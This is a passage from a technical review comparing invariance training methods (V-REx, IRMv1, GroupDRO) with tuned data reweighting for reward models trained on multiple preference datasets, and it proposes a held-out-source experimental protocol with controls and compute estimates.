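ERM++ also has some unfair advantages. With the standard starting weights, which the earlier methods used, it scores 67.6%, slightly below the two best specialised results. Teterwak and colleagues chose the AugMix starting weights after comparing four sets by their accuracy on the test domains, which is a form of oracle selection. Accuracy on ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, would have favoured a different set. However, some of the differences in test accuracy between the sets were far too large to be luck.

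The benefit also varied between datasets. On VLCS, the closest analogue to a pool of preference datasets, ERM++ scored 78.0% and ordinary pooled training 77.3%. Removing weight averaging raised ERM++ to 79.8%. Most of ERM++'s changes have an equivalent for reward models, such as training the new score layer before the rest of the network, but the image results do not show how much each would help.

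### Ordinary choices in reward modelling

Routine decisions in reward modeling, such as the choice of base model, can matter even more. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used the same small collection of answers for every model and tried ten learning rates for each. On RewardBench, the best base model in each size group beat the Llama 3 model, the usual choice, by 3 to 14 points.

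Results differed even among reward models built from three successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3. They scored 84.2%, 81.6% and 80.2%, with the earliest stage doing best.

Ahrabian and colleagues also compared training with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs to training with regression. In regression, the model learns to predict people's ratings of each answer for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of those predictions.

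| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.3% | 88.1% |

Regression won with 37 of the 40 base models, and its average lead over all 40 was 13 points. Both methods were tried with the same number of learning rates, but the comparison was still uneven. The regression models trained for two passes through the data and the Bradley-Terry models for one. The researchers also used validation pairs to search for the best weights for the sum. Ratings of several qualities also contain more information than a single preference. Ahrabian and colleagues report overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and cite earlier work in which the two methods performed about equally on models with around 70 billion parameters.

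Two Bradley-Terry baselines built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored very differently on the same benchmark. The one from Ahrabian and colleagues scored 60.9%, while the one in PRISM's comparison, which was trained on far more data, scored 84.7%. An invariance method could beat the first baseline by 20 points and still score below the second.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the learning rate, training length, base model and data. With the same combined training data, the best model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on its instruction-tuned version scored 72.8%. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although one pass is common practice. The reported scores are somewhat inflated by luck because they come from the best model across settings and seeds, chosen by its score on the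 benchmark itself.

*RewardUQ* (2026) makes a more even comparison, though of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty rather than for invariance. It tuned each of four methods separately on UltraFeedback, tested them on RewardBench, and ranked them by a score that combines accuracy and confidence. No method was consistently best, and the size and starting weights of the language model had the largest effect.

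### Comparing the effects with the reported gains

The effects of tuning and the reported gains are of similar size.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 equally good runs against one run | 1.5 | Calculation |
| Weight averaging added to pooled training | 2.3 | Images |
| ERM++ against ordinary pooled training | 4.7 | Images |
| Earliest against latest stage of Tulu 3 | 4.0 | Reward models |
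| Best base model against Llama 3 of similar size | 3 to 14 | Reward models |
| PRISM against Bradley-Terry | 3.1 | Reward models |
| PRISM against GRM | 0.8 | Reward models |
| CausalRM against the standard model, unseen datasets | 2.6 | Reward models |
| Adversarial training against separate outputs, mismatched pairs | −0.3 to 2.7 | Reward models |

PRISM, GRM and the Bradley-Terry baseline all used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, so differences in model size or family cannot account for PRISM's lead. Luck could account for its 0.8-point lead over GRM. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.8 points, the best of four runs would beat a single run by about that much on average.

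Luck is unlikely to explain CausalRM's 2.6-point lead. With the same standard deviation, a lead that large would require picking the best of about a thousand runs. Better tuning is a more plausible explanation, since the researchers did not tune CausalRM and its baselines equally. ERM++ gained more than 2.6 points from better training alone, but that was on images and combined several changes.

The gain from adversarial training in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment is harder to attribute to tuning. Even without tuning the penalty, they found that adversarial training beat separate outputs at four of the five levels of matching.

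### Why equal trials can still be unfair

Unequal tuning can also disadvantage an invariance method. Ye and colleagues raised the weights of PRISM's two penalties from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and then lowered them to 0.06, without tuning this schedule. The best penalty weight can vary greatly between tasks, as it did for IRM in Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments, so tuning the weights might have increased PRISM's lead.

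Giving every method the same number of trials can still leave some better tuned than others. Suppose pooled training has two settings to tune, learning rate and weight decay, and a third of the search range is good for each. A random trial has a one in nine chance of using good values for both, so 20 trials have a 91% chance of including a good combination. An invariance method may add two more settings, the penalty strength and the length of a warm-up period before the penalty takes effect. If a third of each of those ranges is also good, the chance of good values for all four is one in 81 per trial and 22% over 20 trials. The method would need about 190 trials to reach 91%.

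Simply allowing the extra trials would bring back search luck. If the researcher picked the final model on the test set, luck would raise the invariance method's score after 190 trials by about 0.7 points more than the baseline's after 20, again with a standard deviation of 0.8. Keeping the selection data separate from the test data is therefore more important in larger searches.

A two-stage search needs fewer trials. The researcher first runs 20 trials on the two shared settings without a penalty, then keeps the best values and runs another 20 on penalty strength and warm-up. Under the same assumptions, the chance of getting all four settings right is 82%. Pooled training should then get 40 trials as well. However, the best learning rate may change once the penalty is active, in which case the first stage favours pooled training.

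Trials also differ in how much computation they need. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DIWA needs 15 times as much as a short version of ERM++, which scored 68.4%. The full version of ERM++ used up to four times as much as the short one and scored another half point higher. A developer with a fixed computing budget would want to compare methods using the same total computation, which allows more trials for methods that need less per trial. A researcher who wants to know whether invariance can help at all should instead tune each method until more trials stop improving its validation score.

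## Could reweighting the data mixture give the same gain?

Reweighting the data mixture could give the same gain in many cases, because V-REx and GroupDRO both change how much each source counts in training, and a developer can also do this by adjusting the mixture weights in pooled training. But V-REx can also give a source a negative weight, which no ordinary mixture allows, and sometimes only a negative weight removes a misleading cue. No published study appears to compare an invariant reward model with one trained on a carefully tuned mixture. The evidence comes from the mathematics of the methods, classification experiments, and two studies that reweighted preference data without an invariance penalty.

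### V-REx as a changing mixture

Take the mean $\bar R$ of the $m$ source losses as the base objective and add the V-REx penalty:

$$J = \bar R + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_e (R_e-\bar R)^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\frac{2\beta}{m}\sum_e (R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)$. The deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the $\nabla\bar R$ term cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla J = \frac1m\sum_e \big[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big]\nabla R_e.$$

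This is the gradient of pooled training, except that source $e$ has weight $1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)$ instead of 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds the penalty to the sum of the losses rather than the mean, so its $\beta$ must be $m$ times as large to have the same effect.

Suppose three sources have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta=2$ the weights are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, and a developer could get the same training step by giving the sources 7%, 33% and 60% of the mixture. With $\beta=10$ the weights are −3, 1 and 5, so the step pushes toward a higher loss on the easiest source. The weight on that source becomes negative when $\beta$ exceeds 2.5.

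The weights change with the losses during training but settle by the end. If the reward model is a linear score on frozen features, its loss is convex, so a V-REx solution whose final weights are all positive is also the solution of pooled training with those weights held fixed. In a fully fine-tuned network, the way the weights changed during training may also matter. An experimenter can check this by training with the recorded sequence of weights and no penalty. Even where an equivalent mixture exists, V-REx may find it in fewer training runs, because it has one number to tune, while five sources allow 1,001 mixtures in steps of 10%.

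This equivalence ends when a weight turns negative, as happens in the earlier one-cue model of WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, where the reward model's only input is which answer is longer. Pooled training with equal weights gives length a bonus of 0.38. Raising $\beta$ to about 50 lowers the bonus to 0.28 and keeps every weight positive. Beyond that, RLCD's weight turns negative, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the bonus goes to zero and the weights approach 4.9 for WebGPT, 0.9 for Stack and −2.8 for RLCD. An ordinary mixture can't bring the bonus to zero, because the longer answer wins more than half the time in all three sources. The smallest bonus it can give is 0.23, from training on WebGPT alone.

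### GroupDRO and IRMv1 as weightings

GroupDRO sets source weights openly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write its update as

$$q_e^{(t)} \propto q_e^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\nu R_e\big),$$

where $\nu$ sets how fast the weights change. With the same three losses, equal starting weights and $\nu=1$, one update gives 27%, 33% and 40%. If the losses stayed there for ten updates, the hardest source would have 87% of the weight. GroupDRO's weights thus accumulate over time, while those of V-REx depend only on the current losses. They also never fall below zero, so each step is a step of pooled training on some ordinary mixture.

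In the squared-loss model of Wang and colleagues, GroupDRO can leave part of a shortcut in place because it changes only the mixture of sources over which a cue's predictive signal is averaged. The weight on the cue settles at the difference between that average and the weight decay, divided by the curvature of the loss. If a cue agrees with the label in 90% of one source and 80% of another, its signals are 0.8 and 0.6. Shifting from an equal mixture to the weaker source alone lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the weight on the cue falls only from 0.6 to 0.5.

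IRMv1 assigns weights to individual pairs. Let $g_e=-\mathbb{E}_e[\Delta\,\sigma(-\Delta)]$ be the quantity that it squares and penalises for source $e$. Differentiating $R_e+\lambda g_e^2$ shows that each pair contributes its ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient multiplied by

$$1+2\lambda g_e\big(1-\Delta\,\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

When $g_e$ is positive, the scores on that source are too spread out, and shrinking them would lower the loss. When $g_e$ is negative, they are not spread out enough. The table shows the weights for $\lambda=10$.

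| Score gap $\Delta$ | Scores too spread out ($g_e=0.05$) | Scores too close together ($g_e=-0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (confidently wrong) | 2.24 | −0.24 |
| 0 (undecided) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 (confidently right) | −0.86 | 2.86 |

Two pairs from the same source can get weights of opposite sign, and no choice of source weights can reproduce that step by step. Feature alignment differs even more from reweighting because its penalty ignores the preference labels.

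### When a fixed mixture is enough

In the earlier two-cue example, quality agreed with the label in 75% of pairs in both sources, while length agreed in 90% of source A and 80% of source B. If length instead agreed in 60% of source B, and B made up a share $s$ of the mixture, length would agree in $90-30s$ percent of the pool. Pooled training follows whichever cue agrees more often, so it would follow quality when B made up more than half of the mixture. The table compares this version with the original on a new source where the longer answer wins 55% of the time.

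| B's share of the mixture | Length agrees in pool (B at 60%) | Accuracy on new source | Length agrees in pool (B at 80%) | Accuracy on new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 55% | 89% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% (a tie) | 85% | 55% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% | 55% |
| 100% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 55% |

With B at 60%, merging 90,000 pairs from A with 10,000 from B produces a model that follows length, and an invariance method could show a 20-point gain over it. Giving B three quarters of the weight produces the same 75% without an invariance penalty. In a study that left the mixture at its default, the whole gain would appear to come from the invariance method.

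Reweighting matches the invariant rule here on accuracy but not on loss. Even with all the weight on B, the model keeps a length bonus of 0.41. On a source where the longer answer wins only 10% of the time, this model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but its average loss is 0.70, compared with 0.56 for a model that ignores length.

With B at 80%, no ordinary mixture works, because length is the stronger cue in both sources. Making quality the stronger cue would take a weight above 150% on B and below −50% on A. Removing the length bonus completely would take 400% on B and −300% on A, which V-REx approaches as its penalty grows. A tuned mixture is therefore a necessary control, but it can't replace an invariance method in every case. For a single misleading cue like this one, reweighting can work if and only if that cue is weaker than the sound one in at least one training source.

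Colored MNIST has the same structure as the version with B at 80%, with shape in place of quality and colour in place of length. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that when colour's correlation with the label reversed in the test, accuracy was 17.1% for pooled training, 22.3% for GroupDRO, 68.7% for V-REx and 66.1% for a variant of GroupDRO that allows negative weights. As the calculation predicts, the two methods that could use negative weights succeeded and GroupDRO, which could not, failed. However, the researchers reused the settings of the original IRM experiment, so oracle selection affects these scores too. When they ran V-REx in DomainBed with training-domain validation, it averaged 52.1% over the three Colored MNIST domains, compared with 52.0% for pooled training, so V-REx evidently has the same selection problem that IRM had there.

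Reweighting individual pairs can make pooled training follow quality where reweighting sources cannot. Even with B at 80%, some pairs in each source have a shorter preferred answer. If A and B have equal shares, roughly doubling the weight of those pairs is enough. But the developer has to know that length is the cue to balance, and can't learn this from source labels alone.

### Simple balancing in classification

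In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared cue-based balancing with GroupDRO on two image and two text classification tasks. They defined groups by combining the label with a known cue, such as the type of bird with the background of the photograph. They balanced the data either by sampling rare groups more often or by discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

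The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. The last column is the average when only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping were allowed.

| Method | Faces | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average | Average, weakly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Sampling rare groups more | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
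| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence-pair task. On the other three tasks, it averages 81.3%, the same as sampling rare groups more often, while discarding data averages 82.2%. On the bird task, discarding data gave the highest score even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs.

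On the bird dataset, tuning mattered at least as much as balancing. Upweighting rare groups had beaten pooled training by 24 points in Sagawa and colleagues' earlier experiments, but the gap is 2 points in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, mainly because pooled training scores 85.5% instead of 63.7%. Part of the earlier gain probably came from a weak baseline rather than from the weights. The selection rule also mattered more than the method. Choosing the final model by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered scores by 10 to 17 points for the four methods in the table, whose averages differ by at most 7 points.

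The sentence pairs are the exception in both studies. The misleading cue there is a negation word in the second sentence, which suggests a contradiction but appears in only 7% of the training examples. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing is too drastic for a cue this rare. Discarding data until the groups are equal leaves about 4% of the examples, and the loss of data cancels most of the gain from removing the cue, so the model scores only 1.3 points above pooled training. GroupDRO can respond more gradually. Preference data may resemble this case because length is also a mild cue, though for a different reason. It is present in nearly every pair but wrong in about 40% of them. When Singhal and colleagues discarded WebGPT pairs to balance length, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

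These results show that balancing can give most of GroupDRO's gain when the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. A new preference dataset may differ from the training data in other ways. The researchers also did not test IRM or V-REx.

### When the weights stop mattering

Zhai and colleagues are much more pessimistic about reweighting. They prove that when a model has more parameters than there are training examples, training with fixed weights or GroupDRO produces almost the same final model as pooled training.

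When a linear model is trained with squared loss, every step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable this way fits every example perfectly. Suppose the only example has features (1, 2) and a target of 1. Starting from zero, the parameters can move only along the direction (1, 2), and they stop at (0.2, 0.4) whatever weight the example has. A larger weight only makes them reach that point faster. With many examples, the path may curve, but the end point is still the same.

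Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the gap between the two trained models' predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. They also show that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably reduce accuracy on the training data. In a small demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, pooled training, equal weighting of the two digits and GroupDRO all converged to the same parameters.

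The linear argument also applies to V-REx and IRMv1 when they fit every training example, because their steps are combinations of the same inputs. Once every loss is zero, there is no variance left to penalise. In this setting, an invariance method that trains to a perfect fit therefore has no advantage over a tuned mixture, because both reach the same end point.

Differences in regularisation explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The theorems describe training that continues until the model fits all the training data, while Idrissi and colleagues, who gained 5 to 7 points from balancing and GroupDRO, stopped early and tuned the weight decay. With weak regularisation, the advantage of sampling rare groups more often fell from 4.9 points to 2.3, as the theory predicts. Discarding data lost only 1.5 points of accuracy under the same change, so its lead over pooled training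 grew from 5.3 points to 13.2. The theorems don't cover discarding, because they assume that every example keeps some positive weight in the long run, and a discarded example no longer constrains the final model. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) supports the result for discarding with a proof that removing data to equalise the groups can lower worst-group error when the features have heavy-tailed distributions.

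The practical conclusion is still disputed. Zhai and colleagues write that this whole class of methods cannot deliver robust generalisation, which is too strong given the gains from regularised reweighting. The theorems also describe most reward-model training poorly. Developers often make a single pass through the data, and noisy preference labels keep the loss well above zero, so the data weights still affect the result. They would matter less for a large reward model trained for many passes on a small dataset.

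### Reweighting preference datasets

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) reweighted whole preference sources during reward-model training. They applied their method, MORE, to five datasets: WebGPT, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, a set of summaries and a set of assistant conversations. For each batch, MORE computes each source's gradient at the final score layer and looks for the mixture weights that best cancel the source-specific parts of those gradients. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

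If two sources have gradients of (1, 2) and (1, −1), weights of one third and two thirds give (1, 0), which keeps the direction they share and cancels the one on which they disagree. But if length helps in both sources to different degrees, the gradients might be (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.6), where the second component is length. The weighted average with the smallest norm is then the second gradient, which has a length component of 0.6. MORE, like any other ordinary mixture, cannot reduce that component further.

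Zeng and colleagues report that MORE improved calibration, meaning the probabilities implied by the reward scores were closer to the actual share of correct predictions. They measured this on the five sources they trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the weights help on a new source.

The strongest evidence that reweighting can help a reward model comes from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026), in which every training pair gets its own learned weight. The researchers start with equal weights, train a reward model, and calculate how its loss on a set of target pairs would change if any one training pair counted slightly more. They then adjust the weights accordingly and repeat. The calculation differentiates through long stretches of training, and the method needs several complete training runs.

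The training data were 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot's answer is better. The target was a set of questions on science, mathematics and programming, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking correctness. The reward model had half a billion parameters.

| Training method | Loss on new target pairs |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | about 0.68 |
| Keep the 90% of pairs rated most useful by TRAK | 0.619 |
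| Learned weights | 0.578 |

TRAK, which estimates each training pair's effect on the target loss, was the best of three selection methods. Learned weights lowered the loss by about 15% compared with equal weights, and in a separate run they lowered it from 0.663 to 0.557. Those are large drops, but accuracy may not have improved as much. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the equally weighted model's 0.663 on the target was barely better. That model may still have ranked many pairs correctly but with badly scaled scores.

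A test of rankings suggests that scaling isn't the whole explanation. Driss and colleagues ranked chatbots by their average reward score and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Over nine splits with different held-out chatbots, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights learned to reduce the target loss, and 0.95 with weights learned to improve the ranking.

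These gains were all measured on a source the method had already seen. It learned the weights from 6,796 labelled target pairs and was tested on another 6,796 from the same collection. An invariance method that had never seen the target would be at a severe disadvantage in this comparison. The study shows how much a well-chosen weighting can achieve when the developer knows where the reward model will be used. Target labels are also useful for ordinary training. For every budget of target pairs, the best result came from using 250 of them to learn the weights and training directly on the rest.

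Reweighting can also create a misleading cue. People preferred the shorter answer in 40% of all Arena pairs, but in 81% of the pairs that TracIn, another selection method, ranked in the top 10% for usefulness. A reward model trained on that selection had a loss of 1.74 on the target, far worse than scoring all answers equally. The researchers note that this does not prove that length caused the failure, but a developer who tunes a mixture should check whether the new weights change how strongly length and similar cues predict preference.

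Driss and colleagues came close to testing how to weight whole sources. They combined 45,000 pairs labelled by people with 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, a language model whose judgments matched the human ones 68% of the time. When every pair had equal weight, the Gemini pairs made up 71% of the training loss, and the combined data gave a worse reward model than the human pairs alone. Changing only the weights, to ones learned for each pair, made the combined data better than the human pairs alone. They did not try a single tuned weight for all the Gemini pairs, which a developer could have found with a handful of training runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a separate weight for every pair.

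## What would a decisive comparison look like?

A decisive comparison would hold out one whole preference dataset at a time, tune every method equally without using the held-out data, and include controls that separate the effect of invariance from that of reweighting. The protocol below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from published practice, but nobody appears to have run them together on reward models.

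### Choosing and checking the sources

The experiment needs at least six independent sources, the smallest number at which a unanimous result passes the usual 5% threshold. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all five of five sources 6% of the time, but on all six of six only 3% of the time. With six sources and the spread assumed in the earlier five-dataset example, the 95% interval would still extend 1.7 points each way, so the experiment could confirm a three-point gain but not a one-point gain.

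The sources should differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the answers, and shorter answers should tend to win in at least one source, as in the harmlessness datasets. If they do in only one, the round that holds out that source is the hardest test, because longer answers then tend to win throughout the training data but lose in the test data.

Before training, the experimenter should split merged collections into their original datasets and remove prompts and answers shared between them. Malik and colleagues used a public decontamination toolkit to check their benchmark's prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. The same method could check all 15 pairs of sources.

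The next step is to measure how the sources' preferences differ. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly a dataset rewards particular traits, and a positive score means that annotators favour the trait. Verbosity scores 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM (the conversation dataset) and 0.16 in Arena. Politeness scores 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01 in the same datasets. Neither trait's score changes sign, so these three datasets alone would make a weak test for either trait.

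Such scores do not isolate labelling shift, because the datasets differ in their answers as well as their annotators. To measure the shift directly, the experimenter could have people judge 300 pairs from each source under every source's instructions, which would take 10,800 judgments for six sources. Repeating some judgments would show how much of the disagreement is noise. A cheaper screen would be to score every pair with one independent reward model, as Djuhera and colleagues did to find suspect labels, but that can't distinguish careless annotators from annotators with different tastes.

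### The methods

The comparison should include three versions of pooled training, with dataset weights that are proportional to size, equal, or tuned. Tuning may use only the training sources, with each held out in turn as the target. Driss and colleagues' method of weighting individual preference pairs would be a strong tuned baseline if the held-out source supplied the labelled target pairs it needs. They found that weights learned with a half-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with up to seven billion parameters, so the tuning need not be done at full scale.

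The invariance methods are GroupDRO, V-REx, IRMv1 and a form of feature alignment such as CORAL. GroupDRO should have an option to subtract an ordinary reference model's loss from each source's loss. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) did this when using GroupDRO to choose the data mixture for pretraining language models. Without the subtraction, a source with very noisy labels gets more weight just because its loss stays high. In the paper's experiments, favouring the domains with the highest raw loss worked less well.

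The last model in the comparison also reads a description of the source's annotators and instructions, because a dataset name or number would be useless on an unseen source. This model has information the others lack, so its results should be used to diagnose labelling shift and not be ranked against theirs.

All methods should start from the same language model. General improvements such as weight averaging or GRM's text-generation loss should be available to every method.

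### Two controls for V-REx

A replayed-weights control tests whether a fixed mixture of sources is enough to match V-REx. As shown earlier, each V-REx step is a step of pooled training in which source $e$ has weight $1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)$. Replaying the exact sequence of weights on the same batches would reproduce the V-REx model, so the experimenter instead records the weights during the final V-REx run, averages them for each source, and trains a new model with the averages as fixed mixture weights and no penalty.

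Early in training, the losses are nearly equal and so are the weights, so an average over the whole run may understate the final reweighting. A second replay should use the average from the last quarter of training. If an average weight is negative, no ordinary mixture can match it, so the experimenter should report that and set the weight to zero.

*DoReMi* provides a precedent. Xie and colleagues averaged the GroupDRO weights over training, then trained a new model of the same size on data sampled in those proportions. The table gives the average log-perplexity over 22 kinds of text, where lower is better.

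| Model size | Default mixture | GroupDRO model | New model with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.13 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

The new model performed better at both sizes, and at the larger size the GroupDRO model was worse than the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that sampling data in the right proportions works better than multiplying the losses. The replay should therefore multiply the losses, as V-REx does, so that only the penalty differs. These results are from pretraining, and reward models may behave differently.

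**Shuffled source labels.** This control runs V-REx after randomly shuffling the source labels among the training pairs, which keeps the number of pairs per label the same. Each "source" is then a random sample of the pool, so the labels carry no information about which cues are stable.

The V-REx penalty still has an effect when source labels are shuffled, because small batches differ by chance. Suppose the losses of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each batch contains 16 pairs from each of five sources. The expected variance of the five batch losses from chance alone is 0.0125, so with $\beta=10$ the penalty adds about 0.125 to an objective that starts at 0.69. V-REx with shuffled labels thus discourages uneven losses between pairs, which might help or hurt on new data. Any benefit that remains after shuffling cannot come from invariance across sources. By the same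 logic, most of CARE's advantage on one probing task did not come from invariance, because most of it remained when the environment labels were randomised.

### How to read the results

| Result on held-out sources | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| V-REx beats tuned pooling and both controls | Invariance adds something that a fixed mixture does not |
| V-REx ties with the replayed weights, and both beat equal weights | V-REx found a good mixture |
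| V-REx ties with shuffled labels, and both beat pooling | The penalty helps as general regularisation |
| Tuned pooling matches or beats every invariance method | Mixture tuning is enough for these sources |
| Only the model told about the source improves | Annotators want different things, so no single rule fits |
| All methods tie | The sources contain no harmful unstable cue, or the methods failed to remove it |

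A win for IRMv1 or feature alignment would be harder to interpret, because the replay control applies only to methods that weight whole sources. Shuffling the labels would work as a control for either method.

The last row needs follow-up tests. One could follow *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), which trains a classifier to identify the domain from a model's features. This shows whether any invariance extends beyond the training domains, which it often does not. The experimenter should also check that the penalty changes the model at all. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) did this by varying the penalty strength, which changed the error on one benchmark by four standard deviations.

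The planted-phrase test suggested earlier, with the cue reversed in the held-out source, would be a further check. If V-REx can't beat pooled training there, its implementation or tuning is probably at fault, and its tie on the real data is weak evidence against invariance training.

### Choosing settings without the test source

The experimenter should choose settings by DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule, applied only to the training sources. If UltraFeedback is held out for testing, the experimenter trains five models with each of 20 random settings, leaving out a different training source each time. As in DomainBed, the whole procedure runs three times with new settings and seeds.

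The search therefore takes

$$6 \text{ test sources} \times 5 \text{ inner folds} \times 20 \text{ settings} \times 3 \text{ repeats} = 1{,}800$$

training runs per method, plus $6\times3=18$ final runs. Half of the search runs are redundant if all test sources share the same settings and seeds. With UltraFeedback as the test source and WebGPT as the inner fold, the model trains on the same four sources as it does with the roles swapped. Six sources have only 15 such pairs, so 900 search runs are enough.

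The replayed-weights control needs no search because it uses V-REx's settings. The other eight methods and the shuffled-label control each need their own search. With shared runs and one replay, the full experiment takes 8,280 runs.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training and evaluating a two-billion-parameter reward model with 10,000 training pairs took 4,755 seconds on a V100, an older graphics processor. Training updated only a small set of added parameters. A small network on frozen features took 33 seconds. At those speeds, the full experiment would take about 10,900 hours with the larger model and 76 hours with frozen features, not counting the time to compute the features.

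### Cheaper designs

| Design | Runs per method | V100 hours per method |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, two-billion-parameter model | 1,818 | 2,400 |
| Same, with shared inner folds | 918 | 1,210 |
| Selection on the training sources only | 360 | 480 |
| Frozen-feature search, then fine-tuning of the best three settings | 900 small, 108 large | 150 |
| Frozen features throughout, with shared inner folds | 918 | 8 |

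Selecting models by their performance on the training sources would favour those that exploit unstable cues, as it did in Colored MNIST, and so could hide the benefit the experiment is meant to detect.

Training on frozen features loses some accuracy compared with fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on prompts from HH-RLHF, using other reward models in place of annotators. Small networks on frozen features matched the fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, because the fine-tuned model gained more from extra and cleaner labels. The small networks' results also varied less between runs, which would make small differences easier to detect.

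The bigger limitation of comparing the methods on frozen features is that fine-tuning may satisfy an invariance penalty in ways that fixed features don't allow. A win on frozen features would show that the preference datasets contain cues worth removing, but not that the method can remove them from a fully trained reward model.

Small fine-tuned models avoid that problem, but the best settings may change with model size. In *DoReMi*, an 8-billion-parameter model benefited more from mixture weights from a 280-million-parameter model than from those from a 1-billion-parameter model. It is unknown whether penalty strengths transfer between sizes.

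The two-stage design in the fourth row is probably the best compromise. For each test source, it tests all 20 settings on frozen features, then repeats the inner folds once with fine-tuning for the best three. It would miss a setting that works only with fine-tuning, so those three should include different penalty strengths.

### What to measure on the held-out sources

The main outcome for each held-out source is the invariance method's accuracy minus that of tuned pooled training, averaged over the three repeats. The experimenter should publish all six differences and calculate the interval from them, not from the individual test pairs.

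The main comparison should be fixed in advance. If a study tests four invariance methods against pooled training, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%. A method that beat pooled training on every source would then need eight sources to reach significance.

Performance on the worst source matters too, but the source with the lowest raw accuracy would usually be the one with the noisiest labels. It is more informative to measure how far each method falls short of a reward model trained on each held-out source's own training data, and report the largest shortfall. Average Bradley-Terry loss should be reported alongside accuracy, since some of the failures described earlier change confidence without changing any ranking.

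### Does higher accuracy make a better chatbot?

Developers usually want a reward model so they can improve a chatbot, but preference accuracy predicts that improvement poorly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with each of six reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human preferences. After one pass through the prompts, improvement had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answer pairs and 0.83 with reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the chatbot's own answers to a prompt.

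The negative correlation arises partly because the researchers built one of the six models to be perfectly accurate with very low variance. But any reward model that scores all the chatbot's likely answers nearly the same provides little signal for reinforcement learning, even if it ranks them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles this minimum time.

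Invariance penalties can compress a reward model's scores, so the experimenter should put all the reward models on a common scale before training chatbots, as Razin and colleagues did, and report the remaining differences in variance. Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers is also worth measuring. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was 76.2% accurate on such pairs but 58.7% accurate on the chatbot's answers. The one trained only on the chatbot's answers was 63.0% accurate on UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% accurate on the chatbot's answers.

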